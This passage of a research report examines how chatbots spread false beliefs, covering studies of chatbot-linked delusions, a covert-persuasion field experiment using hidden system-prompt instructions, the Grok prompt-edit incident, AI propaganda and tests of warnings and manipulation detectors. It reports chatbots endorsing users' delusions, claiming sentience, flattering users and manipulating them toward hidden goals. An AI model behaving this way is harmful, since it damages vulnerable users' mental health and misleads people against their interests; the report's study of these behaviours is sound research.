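The researchers built a statistical model to predict whether the next message would endorse a delusion, based on who had endorsed one before and how recently. When they removed the chatbot's influence on the user from the model, its predictions became significantly worse. So the chatbot's earlier messages helped predict what the user would say, even after accounting for the user's own earlier messages.

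| Influence | Initial strength | Turns until half of it is gone | Average influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |

The strengths are in log-odds, so an average influence of 0.38 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 1.5, and 1.09 by about 3. A user's delusional message strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but this effect soon faded. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer, and on average it was about as large as the effect of the user's own earlier messages.

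On average, the chatbot's influence on itself was the largest, and once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to continue. This suggests that sycophancy is only part of the problem, because a chatbot can sustain a delusion by staying consistent with its earlier mistakes, even when the user isn't pressing it.

However, a chatbot's messages can predict what a user will say without causing it. Suppose a user hints at a delusion too subtly for the AI classifier to detect, the chatbot spells it out, and the user then states it openly. In the model, this would look like the chatbot influencing the user, even though the user already held the belief. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their model ignores classification errors and that unobserved causes may explain some of the pattern. They didn't compare these logs with those of people who used chatbots just as heavily without becoming deluded.

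### How newer models respond

Most of the conversations with a known model were with GPT-4o. To see whether other models would do the same, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) created a test called *DelusionEval* from the logs of 18 users. They selected 589 passages of up to 20 messages in which the original chatbot had behaved badly or, for some tests, had tried to discourage harm. They gave each model the real conversation up to one of the user's messages, had it write the next reply, and used another AI to judge that reply. Later tests in the same passage kept the original chatbot's replies instead of the tested model's, so a better answer never changed what the user said next.

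| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Claimed or implied sentience |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85.4% | 81.1% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 36.7% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% |

The original chatbots' replies are a misleading baseline because the researchers deliberately picked passages where the chatbots had done badly. GPT-4o wrote most of those replies, yet it did much better when tested again. Compared with that second result, which is a fairer baseline, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 look much safer, Gemini 3.1 Pro looks about the same, and Grok 4.20 looks worse. Newer models aren't always better, since GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than GPT-4o, endorsed delusions half as often.

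Long conversations seem to weaken these improvements. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 another 350 earlier messages, it failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1% of replies, up from 30.0%. The 20-message test may make models look safer than they would be after weeks of conversation. It also leaves out memory features that carry information between conversations. No real user read the new replies, so the test can't show whether a better reply would have changed anyone's mind.

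### Cause, accelerator or content?

A chatbot might cause a delusion in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. It might make an illness that was already developing start earlier or become more severe. Or it might only supply the content of a delusion that the person would have had anyway.

Torous points out that people have long had delusions about radio and television without anyone concluding that broadcasting causes psychosis. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) reply in *Characterizing the spiral* that a chatbot can help build the delusion by copying the user's language, creating personal content and agreeing with the user without checking claims against reality. Torous also accepts that chatbots, unlike television, really do talk back.

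Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (2026) proposes that a chatbot's sycophancy and errors interact with a vulnerability the user already has. This seems more plausible than the idea that a chatbot could make anyone psychotic, but it is hard to test, because researchers could say after any case that the person must have been vulnerable. A chatbot could also contribute without persuading the user of anything, by keeping a predisposed person awake and away from friends.

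The best clinical evidence comes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Zachary Bergson and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients for words such as "ChatGPT", then read the notes of those with psychosis. They judged that 28 patients had psychosis linked to chatbot use, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). Their preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, reports that another 17 patients with psychosis had used chatbots without apparent harm.

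Of the 28 patients, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, but in most of the 28 cases the chatbot had worsened symptoms that had already begun. *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) reports that the raters judged the chatbot to be a catalyst in only three cases, which leaves at least 14 first-episode patients for whom it wasn't judged a catalyst. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, suggests that people in the early stages of psychosis are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them.

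These results favour the view that chatbots mostly speed up or worsen an illness that is already developing. They aren't conclusive, because the raters worked from clinical notes and used an unvalidated rating system. A doctor may also find early symptoms in hindsight that nobody would otherwise have called an illness.

### What would settle it?

Researchers can't ethically run the obvious experiment, which would be to assign people to a chatbot that encourages delusions and see who becomes ill. But the three explanations make different predictions about things they can observe:

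| If the chatbot mainly... | New cases in the population | The person without the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Causes delusions | More people become ill over their lifetimes | Would probably have stayed well |
| Speeds up an illness | People become ill younger, but the lifetime total changes little | Would probably have become ill later |
| Supplies the content | No change in number or age | Would have had a different delusion at about the same time |

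Researchers could test the middle column against records of first psychotic episodes, although a small increase would be hard to detect. To see whether a patient's symptoms or heavy chatbot use came first, they need dated chat logs, medical records and accounts from relatives. Psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, and researchers at Stanford plan to compare chat logs with patients' mental health histories and treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. Better still, researchers could follow a large group of people, including many who never become ill, starting before they use chatbots heavily.

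Changes to chatbots could also help show whether they cause delusions. In April 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o too sycophantic. If sycophancy causes delusions, new cases should have risen soon after the update, and more among ChatGPT users than among other people. The reports that Morrin and colleagues could date cluster between April and September 2025. But there were only 86, and the project began collecting reports that August, when people would have remembered recent cases best. At Vanderbilt, 24 of the 28 patients came after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, but chatbot use was also growing quickly.

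### How common are these conversations?

The only estimate that covers all of a chatbot's users comes from OpenAI. In October 2025, it estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to Santa Clara University. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so that would be about 560,000 people. It now has about 900 million, and the same share would be about 630,000.

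OpenAI's rate does not measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed. The World Health Organization estimates that roughly one person in 300 has schizophrenia, several times OpenAI's rate, so every user OpenAI counted could have been ill already. The rate could also miss people like Brooks, whose conversations about mathematics might not have looked like signs of psychosis.

The 28 Vanderbilt patients were 0.013% of everyone who received mental health care there, or about one in 7,700. That rate is probably too low, because doctors often don't ask about chatbots, and people who recover without treatment don't appear in the records. Only 55 of the 185 reports to the Human Line Project mentioned seeing a health professional.

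Catalyst cases could affect many people and still be too rare for Torous to see a wave of patients. Suppose chatbots triggered delusions in one previously healthy user in 100,000. That would be 9,000 people among 900 million users, but a hospital with as many mental health patients as Vanderbilt might see only two of them.

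## How much false belief does AI persuasion cause outside experiments?

Most people who pick up an ordinary false belief from a chatbot never see a doctor about it, so they don't appear in medical records, and nobody knows how many there are. The most direct evidence comes from a field experiment that ended in autumn 2026, in which a chatbot quietly argued with its users for eight weeks. The experiment measured an opinion about policy rather than belief in a false claim, but it shows how much a chatbot can persuade people who are using it for their own purposes.

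### Eight weeks with a chatbot that had an agenda

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service with web search, voice and most other features of commercial assistants. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. The chatbot behaved normally for four weeks, while participants got used to it by doing paid tasks such as planning a trip. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups.

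The 1,422 people in the stealth group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income (UBI), a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. The chatbot could raise UBI only once, in a sentence or two, and only when the conversation was already about a related topic, such as jobs or taxes. The control group used the same chatbot without these instructions. The third group did too, but during the final survey they also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. The researchers paid everyone to have at least ten conversations a week.

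| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Net change if people had voted on paying every adult $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

One open conversation therefore moved people about ten times as far as eight weeks of hidden persuasion. The hidden persuasion may have had no effect, since the 95% interval for its effect runs from zero to 0.069 SD.

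### Why the hidden arguments did so little

The chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up UBI. It did so in about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested conversations about money on the home page. Even then, 40% of the stealth group never saw UBI mentioned.

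The 0.034 SD is an average over the whole group, including people who never heard the chatbot argue its assigned side. Velez and colleagues also estimated the effect on those who did. Being in the stealth group raised the share of people who heard the argument at least once by 51 percentage points. Some mentions of UBI were too balanced to count as arguments. If the secret instructions affected only people who heard the argument, the whole effect came from about half the group, so the effect on them was about twice the average. The published estimate is 0.068 SD, or 0.09 points on the five-point scale.

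So rare exposure explains a factor of two, and the open conversation was still about five times as effective after accounting for that. One likely reason is that a passing remark contains much less information. The sentences that named UBI totaled 54 words in a typical stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

Timing must also explain some of the gap. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many people in the stealth group had last heard about UBI days or weeks earlier. In the *Science* experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If the effect on opinions about UBI fades at the same rate, the open conversation's effect would have shrunk to about 0.14 SD after a month, which is still larger than the stealth effect, but not ten times larger. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey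 four weeks later that could have checked this, but they cancelled it because the stealth effect was so small.

They also report that hearing the argument more often made no difference. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings heard it 1.87 times on average, compared with 0.78 times for those with the fewest, but they moved no further. I wouldn't put much weight on this, because the experiment was unlikely to detect an effect. If every persuasive conversation had added the same amount, the two groups would have differed by only about 0.03 SD, which is well within the margin of error.

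### Users became a little suspicious

At the end of the eight weeks, people in the stealth group were slightly more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot felt biased and was trying to persuade them (differences of about 0.12 and 0.13 points on a five-point scale). They were also a little less willing to recommend the chatbot or keep using it.

Velez and colleagues argue that a company trying this could drive its users away. That may be true of a more forceful attempt, but the stealth attempt doesn't seem to have put users off much. The stealth group trusted the chatbot as much as the others did and sent it about as many messages. People noticed the open persuasion far more, by 1.55 SD. A company relying only on a system prompt would have to choose between effective and unnoticed persuasion. It could also train the model to be more persuasive, which the researchers didn't try.

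Other features of the experiment probably made persuasion easier than usual. The researchers chose UBI because few Americans have firm opinions about it, and they paid people to keep talking. But participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive content, which could have made them more careful. The entry rules did not screen for mental health.

The study's main limitation here is that supporting or opposing UBI isn't a factual error. A smaller pilot in the same paper comes closer to testing factual belief. For nine days in July 2026, whenever the chatbot's 4,423 users brought up social media and mental health, it gave some of them a one-sided case that social media is good for mental health and gave the rest a balanced account. The researchers paid people to discuss the subject, so low exposure wasn't a problem.

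The one-sided chatbot moved answers to five questions by 0.17 SD on average. The effect was 0.10 SD three weeks later and had almost gone after nine. One of the questions was whether scientists agree that social media is harmful. Participants' belief that scientists agree fell by 0.19 SD and was still about 0.1 SD lower eight weeks later. A hidden instruction can apparently change what people think experts believe. But the participants didn't necessarily end up with a false belief, because the research on social media is mixed and some of them may have overestimated the consensus before. The researchers also hadn't preregistered this analysis.

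### When Grok changed the subject

On 14 May 2025, Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers posts on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa to people who hadn't asked about it. Attacks on white farmers happen there, but there is no good evidence of a genocide. When a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics, Grok gave them and then discussed white farmers, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025).

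Grok told one user that its creators had instructed it to address the topic, SpaceDaily reports. A chatbot's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but xAI similarly said that an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish the prompts and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. It had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February, according to The Decoder (2025).

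The episode shows how quickly one edit can change what a chatbot tells a very large number of people, but not whether anyone believed what the chatbot said. I suspect few did, because someone who asks about baseball and gets a lecture on South Africa has good reason to be suspicious, and the posts were public, so people could compare them.

The Grok incident was easy to catch because it was clumsy. A hidden instruction like the one in the UBI experiment would be much harder to spot from outside, so we can't judge from news reports how often anyone gives an AI such instructions.

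### How often people talk politics with chatbots

Most persuasion experiments required participants to discuss the topic. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that it is unclear whether people would hold such long, information-dense conversations voluntarily. (The institute, a UK government body, took part in the *Science* experiments.) Usage data suggest that they don't often do so.

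Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week in September:

| Subject of US conversations with Claude | Share |
|---|---|
| Politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| Elections or voting | 0.51% |
| Asking whom or what to vote for | 0.01% |

At these average rates, someone who had ten conversations a week would have about 30 a year that touched on politics and two or three about elections. They would ask for voting advice about once every 20 years.

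The figures behind these averages vary a lot between people and over time. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day, about 10% of US conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, ten times the September share. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. But in contests that get little attention, such as elections for judges, people were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide.

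I expect a chatbot to have the most influence there, because voters know so little about these candidates. A false belief would also be least likely to attract attention there.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a voter called Taylor who asked Claude how to vote strategically in the Los Angeles mayoral primary to keep the Republican, Spencer Pratt, out of the final round. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, instead of a city councillor, Nithya Raman. Bass and Raman both advanced, and Pratt was eliminated. Claude's advice rested on a forecast that a voter would find hard to check, though the advice was not a falsehood.

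Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an outside analysis of Anthropic's data, found that only about half a percent of US conversations were about politics, similar to the share about home furnishing. Anthropic's own figure was 5.75%, so the analysis must have used a narrower definition. Only 3% of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation, but the share of conversations about politics rose by about 20% in states that held primaries in May.

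All these figures cover only politics and come from one company, and Claude's users may not be typical. The UBI chatbot's influence was limited because it had few chances to bring up UBI. That limit wouldn't protect people who ask about a symptom or a supplement from a wrong answer, because they have already chosen the topic and want an answer.

### What real campaigns have achieved

The best-studied propaganda campaign that used AI is DC Weekly, a Russian influence operation's website that posed as an American news outlet. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) collected 22,889 of its articles from April to November 2023. Until September, the site mostly copied articles from outlets that already shared its slant, such as RT, and replaced their names with its own. Then it began using GPT-3 to rewrite articles, and sometimes published the model's notes by mistake. In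 one, the model wrote that the article favoured Republicans and portrayed Democrats negatively "in accordance with the provided context".

After the change, DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in its busier period before. It also covered more topics, because it could take a mainstream article and add the slant itself. Wack and colleagues can't rule out that the operators made other changes at the same time, such as hiring more people. Survey participants found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones.

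The site's biggest success was a made-up story that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, including members of the US Congress. Wack and colleagues describe the site's fictional stories as "carefully crafted" and don't say that an AI wrote them. They think the AI-rewritten articles mainly made the site look like a real newspaper. AI may have helped the yacht story by making its source look respectable.

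| Campaign | Output | Reach | Change in belief among real audiences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia's Internet Research Agency, 2016, without AI | Almost 1,000 items a week | About 126 million Facebook users | Still disputed |
| DC Weekly, 2023 | 2.4 times as many articles after adopting AI | Tens of thousands repeated one story | Not measured |
| Five operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject | Posts, and replies to their own posts | None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of spread | Not measured |
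| AI text messages from one campaign, 2026 | Messages to targeted voters | 1.7% replied | Not measured |

The 2016 figures come from *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, which puts the agency's staff at 400. The last two rows come from Tadepalli.

DC Weekly averaged about 650 articles a week over the eight months, not far below the output of the agency's 400 staff. But much of DC Weekly's output was copied and pasted, which was easy long before AI. The number of articles is therefore a poor measure of a campaign's power. Reach isn't much better, because the 126 million figure for Russian posts in 2016 includes people who scrolled past one without reading it.

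Campaign text messages that invite voters to talk with an AI are the closest real-world equivalent to the persuasion experiments. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes bots that imitate a candidate and can talk with thousands of voters at once. People in the political texting industry disagree about whether AI makes these messages more useful.

At the 1.7% reply rate, a campaign that texted 10,000 voters would hear back from about 170. If the AI changed their views as much as the open conversation changed people's views on UBI, a net of about 36 would switch sides (170 × 0.21), or about one in 280 of the voters texted. The true number is probably smaller, because only 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, and voters have firmer views on candidates than on UBI.

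Tadepalli also looks for signs of AI persuasion in the midterm results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that. He argues that Republicans should have beaten their polls if the ads had worked. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

This evidence is weak because polls can be wrong for many reasons, Republicans might have done even worse without the ads, and an AI-generated ad differs from a conversation with an AI. I find the low reply rate and the poor reach of foreign operations more convincing, because they show directly that few people were paying attention.

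### Do people pass these claims on?

A claim that reaches few people can still spread if those people repeat it. In the conspiracy experiments, a chatbot's arguments substantially raised people's belief in a theory but made them only slightly more willing to post about it. The yacht story shows that falsehoods outside experiments can spread much more widely, though some people who repeated it may not have believed it.

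When people repeat a false claim, its spread depends on how many others each new believer convinces. Suppose a chatbot misleads 100 people, and every ten believers convince two others, who go on to convince people at the same rate. The total will be 125 (100 / 0.8). If every ten convince five, it will be 200. If every ten convince more than ten, the claim will keep spreading until there are too few people left to convince. Nobody has measured this rate for beliefs that started in a conversation with a chatbot. Measuring it would be hard because someone who repeats a chatbot's claim aloud usually leaves no record of where it came from.

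Averages may also be misleading, because a campaign might need to fool only one or two influential readers. A politician who repeats a false story, for example, can reach more people than the website that first published it.

### Is there a shortage of falsehoods?

Felix Simon and Sacha Altay aren't surprised by the poor results of AI campaigns, because they think demand limits misinformation more than supply does. There are already more false stories than people care to read, so using AI to write more adds little. Simon gives some of their reasons in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*: political views are hard to change, people are sceptical of political messages, and every new message has to compete for attention. People can also learn to discount a chatbot they distrust, as they do with newspapers and politicians.

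Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and getting someone's attention the difficult part. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The text costs almost nothing, so a saving of only a quarter to a half suggests most of the money is spent reaching people.

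Simon and Altay's argument depends on how people find what they read. Suppose someone sees ten posts a day, one of them false, and AI doubles the supply of false posts. If they choose what to read by source or interest, they may still see one false post in ten. If their feed is closer to a random sample of all posts, the false share rises to two in eleven, or 18%. Real feeds are somewhere in between. They favour posts that people engage with, so the argument is stronger if the new false posts are dull than if they are engaging.

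The UBI experiment mostly supports them, since the chatbot could persuade people but seldom got the chance. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) also mostly supports them, concluding that AI probably doesn't out-persuade professionals outside the lab. But Linch also finds it surprisingly hard to know how persuasive current systems are, partly because persuasion includes things like building relationships and capturing attention, which a single-conversation experiment hardly tests.

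Simon worries more about trust. If people come to think that AI is corrupting elections and the news, they may lose confidence in institutions even where AI is doing very little. In those cases, their belief about AI would also be false, though they could form it without a chatbot persuading them.

### Four replies

**People are bringing their questions to chatbots.** An advertiser has to win someone's attention, but a chatbot already has it when the user asks a question. As people rely on chatbots more, the difficulty of getting attention limits AI persuasion less. Chatbots can also pass propaganda on to people who never visit a propaganda site. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, found that ten leading AI tools repeated false claims from a pro-Kremlin network 33% of the time. That rate applies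 only to tests about those particular claims, though, and few users will ever ask about them. I think attention does matter less as a limit on the spread of errors in general, but this is much less clear for deliberate persuasion, which still depends on users asking a relevant question.

**Small effects add up.** If 20 million voters used a chatbot that shifted a net 1% of them, a net 200,000 would change sides, enough to decide a close election. Velez and colleagues accept that an effect as small as theirs could matter. But their estimate of 1 percentage point is very uncertain, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7. Their chatbot also argued against whatever each person thought, while a company with an agenda would push everyone in the same direction. The company might do somewhat better if it pushed towards UBI, because the stealth effect was 0.057 SD among opponents of the policy and 0.022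 SD among supporters. A tiny average shift could also hide a few people in every thousand who now firmly believe a falsehood.

**AI accounts can work together.** Hundreds of fake accounts could make an unpopular claim look popular, or repeat it until it sounds familiar. An investigator told Axios that such operations are getting cheaper and that more firms can now offer them (*Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, 2025). Tadepalli describes a recent example in which hundreds of accounts posted against US limits on chip exports, but doubts that a post from an unknown account has ever changed anyone's mind.

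He may be right about any single post, but the effect of repetition doesn't depend on one post being convincing. His impression that the bots he sees on Twitter don't persuade anyone also leaves out the bots he mistook for people. The evidence lacks a comparison of beliefs between people who saw such a campaign and similar people who didn't.

**Some people want confirmation.** Simon and Altay take demand for misinformation as given and consider whether more supply would change anything. It might change little for a popular conspiracy theory, because believers can already find many videos about it. But no video covers one man's suspicion that his neighbour is poisoning his dog, or a formula he came up with last week. A chatbot that agrees with its users can supply, on request, arguments for beliefs like these that they would not have found elsewhere.

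This seems to me the best of the four replies because it doesn't depend on a propagandist or on competition for people's attention. But it is the least tested outside short experiments. The chatbot in the UBI study argued against users' opinions for eight weeks, and nobody has yet run the same experiment with a chatbot that supports their opinions.

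## What protects people from being misled?

A chatbot leaves a user with a lasting false belief only if it states a falsehood, the user accepts it and nothing corrects it afterwards. Protections can act at any of these points, and companies and governments can also limit what chatbots may do. Most of the experiments have tested warnings to users, which are cheap to add and easy to require by law.

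### Warning people that a chatbot may have motives

The warnings described so far mostly had little effect. Labelling policy messages as AI-written didn't make them less persuasive, and telling people that an AI would try to change their minds made little difference to how well it argued them out of conspiracy theories. Orchinik and Rand (2026) had more success with a short warning about motives in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. Participants read that LLMs aren't always accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue.

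The two experiments included 3,208 Americans. Participants discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 in the first experiment and one of 15 political topics with Grok 4.5 in the second. The AI argued against each person's initial view, or for a randomly chosen side if the person started near the middle. The warning reduced the change in people's views by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%). Telling people which side the AI would take, in addition to warning them, made no clear further difference.

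The true reduction may be somewhat smaller than 48%. That figure combines 32 comparisons, 30 of which had only about 27 people in each group. If an unwarned group's views happened to shift a lot, that comparison would show a larger percentage reduction and would also tend to count for more in the average. The 48% reduction amounted to about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

Trust in generative AI fell by only 0.8 points out of 100, which could easily be chance. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warning protects people without making them distrust AI in general. But someone can report the same general trust and still reject an accurate claim they would otherwise have believed. The AI in these experiments always tried to change a political opinion, so the experiments don't show how the warning affects belief in true or false claims.

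### When the chatbot is right

In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison tested a warning in an experiment with 2,144 Americans who held an economic misconception, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1 tried to correct them by arguing for the consensus among academic economists, under instructions not to make up evidence.

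Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party they opposed. A stronger version added a photo of Sam Altman with a politician from that party. It also told Republicans that Altman had donated to Joe Biden's re-election campaign, and Democrats that he had donated to Donald Trump's inaugural fund. Both statements were true, but the warning selectively told each group about the donation to the side they opposed.

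The chatbot reduced agreement with the misconception by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 when people got no warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, when they got the stronger warning. Among people who had held the misconception strongly, 34.4% gave it up completely without the warning and 22.1% did with it. The warning therefore left people with more false beliefs. People who were warned also argued with the chatbot more and trusted AI chatbots slightly less.

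In DiGiuseppe and Robison's 2026 preprint, another group read an even-handed warning that AI may be biased despite its developers' efforts. The warning had an effect of 0.017 SD, which is close to zero. Perhaps people discount a chatbot only when they have reason to think it is working against them, and a reminder that AI is fallible doesn't give them one. The motive warning did, but the experiments that tested it also covered different topics.

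People can be suspicious of a correct chatbot even when no one has warned them about it. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) describes transcripts from the 2024 conspiracy experiment in which believers dismissed the AI as naive. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker."

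### What a good warning would have to achieve

Suppose a chatbot makes 100 claims, 80 true and 20 false, and an unwarned user accepts 80% of each kind. One warning makes the user half as likely to accept any claim, true or false. Another helps the user recognise false claims.

| | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | False share of accepted claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 64 | 16 | 20% |
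| Warning that causes general suspicion | 32 | 8 | 20% |
| Warning that improves discernment | 60 | 6 | 9% |

The first warning prevents eight false beliefs, but also 32 true ones. An experiment that measured only false claims would show that the warning halved false beliefs. General suspicion makes more sense if most of the chatbot's claims are false. If 20 were true and 80 false, the same warning would prevent 32 false beliefs and only eight true ones. But users who knew whether their chatbot's claims were mostly true or mostly false would hardly need the warning.

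Attempts to teach discernment have had mixed results. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), some of the 274 participants played the part of a language model in training, predicting words and choosing the replies that would earn the highest reward, while a control group watched a video on the history of AI. A chatbot then asked them to donate to Save the Children, pressed them for money without giving a cause, or steered them towards a particular hotel. The tutorial reduced the odds that people went along with the chatbot by 42%, but the margin of error runs from 4% to 65%.

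This looks more like general resistance than discernment, because people also became less likely to give to the charity. Among those who paid, the tutorial group gave more to the charity than the control group ($72 versus $63) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43 versus $61). Fan and colleagues see this as a sign that people responded differently to ethical and malicious requests, but the evidence is weak because the people who chose to pay may have differed between the two groups.

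In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave some high school students a text about how ChatGPT works and where it fails. The students then solved maths puzzles with advice that was wrong half the time. They adopted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions, and the text didn't reduce this. The text may also have made students ignore correct answers more often, according to a University of Warwick summary.

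A student can know that ChatGPT makes mistakes without knowing which answers are wrong. Other kinds of help have had a similar problem. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study in which three interventions reduced overreliance in some settings but generally did not help people rely on AI more appropriately.

### Warnings about flattery, and warnings during the conversation

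A warning may be less useful when the chatbot agrees with the user. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a warning banner above the chat throughout.

The banner "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. A more explicit banner, which warned that the chatbot might validate people even when they were wrong, made people trust the chatbot less and consider it less objective. But they still felt almost as much in the right as people who saw no banner (a difference of 0.08 SD, which could be due to chance) and were no more willing to repair the relationship. The experiment can't rule out a small benefit of up to about 0.19 SD.

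People warned that a chatbot will flatter them may still like its conclusion, so they may have less motive to resist than people warned that it will argue against them. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery works by making people feel understood, which the banners didn't change. People may also assume the warning applies to someone else. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) reports that some readers even took AI disclaimers as a sign of honesty.

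Specific warnings during a conversation look more promising. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built an interface that marks manipulative tactics, such as flattery or false urgency, in a chatbot's replies and explains what hidden goal they might serve. They tested it on 488 people who asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal. People with the interface moved 78% less towards that goal than people without it.

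All participants talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment can't show how often the interface would wrongly flag an honest one, or how people would react if it did. An operator who wants to mislead users also has no reason to install such a tool, so it would have to come from the user or someone independent.

If a warning fails, a correction can still help, as the second AI's did in the conspiracy experiments. But people may come to depend on these corrections. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, an AI corrected people's mistakes while they talked with it, but their accuracy on new items without its help declined over four weeks.

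### Changing what the model says

Protections built into the model don't depend on users noticing anything. The simplest is refusal, which largely kept GPT-5.2 from promoting conspiracy theories. But a model can refuse only if it recognises that a claim is false. That is easy for the claim that the Moon landings were faked, but much harder for an invented story about a local council candidate. Someone determined to spread false claims can also switch to a model without such safeguards.

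Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. An honest company could add this instruction to its system prompt with almost no effort, but a dishonest operator can leave it out. The developer can guard against this by training the model to be accurate regardless of the operator's instructions.

Developers can also train against sycophancy. For example, they can reward a model for giving the same factual answer in two conversations that differ only in what the user believes. The training also needs conversations in which the user presents good evidence and the model should change its answer, or the model may learn to stick to its answers regardless of evidence. The large differences between models in *DelusionEval* suggest that developers have a good deal of control over how often a model endorses a user's delusion.

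### Why checking each claim isn't enough

A developer could have another AI check every factual claim before the user sees it. This would catch invented studies and wrong figures, but not a misleading choice of facts. Suppose ten good trials have tested a supplement, and it worked in three. A chatbot that accurately describes those three trials and leaves out the other seven would pass this check, but its user would probably conclude that the supplement works.

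Selection and framing can influence people in this way even when nobody intends it. AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* reports a study by Matthew Shu, Daniel Karell and colleagues in which chatbots' accurate answers about history had modest effects on people's opinions, although nobody had told the chatbots to persuade anyone.

A checker can detect misleading selection by comparing the answer with what it left out. For the supplement, the checker could compare the trials in the answer with a list of all ten. Another way is to ask readers what they believe after reading the answer, which takes longer than automatic checking but measures what people take away. If most of them think that most of the trials succeeded, the answer is misleading, even if every sentence is accurate.

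### Google DeepMind's test for manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured both what a model does and how people respond. The study tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed a public policy, divided imaginary money between two made-up investment funds or chose between two made-up supplements.

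The researchers told one version of the model to use manipulative tactics to pursue a hidden goal. They gave another version a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. A third group of participants read one-sided information cards instead of talking to an AI.

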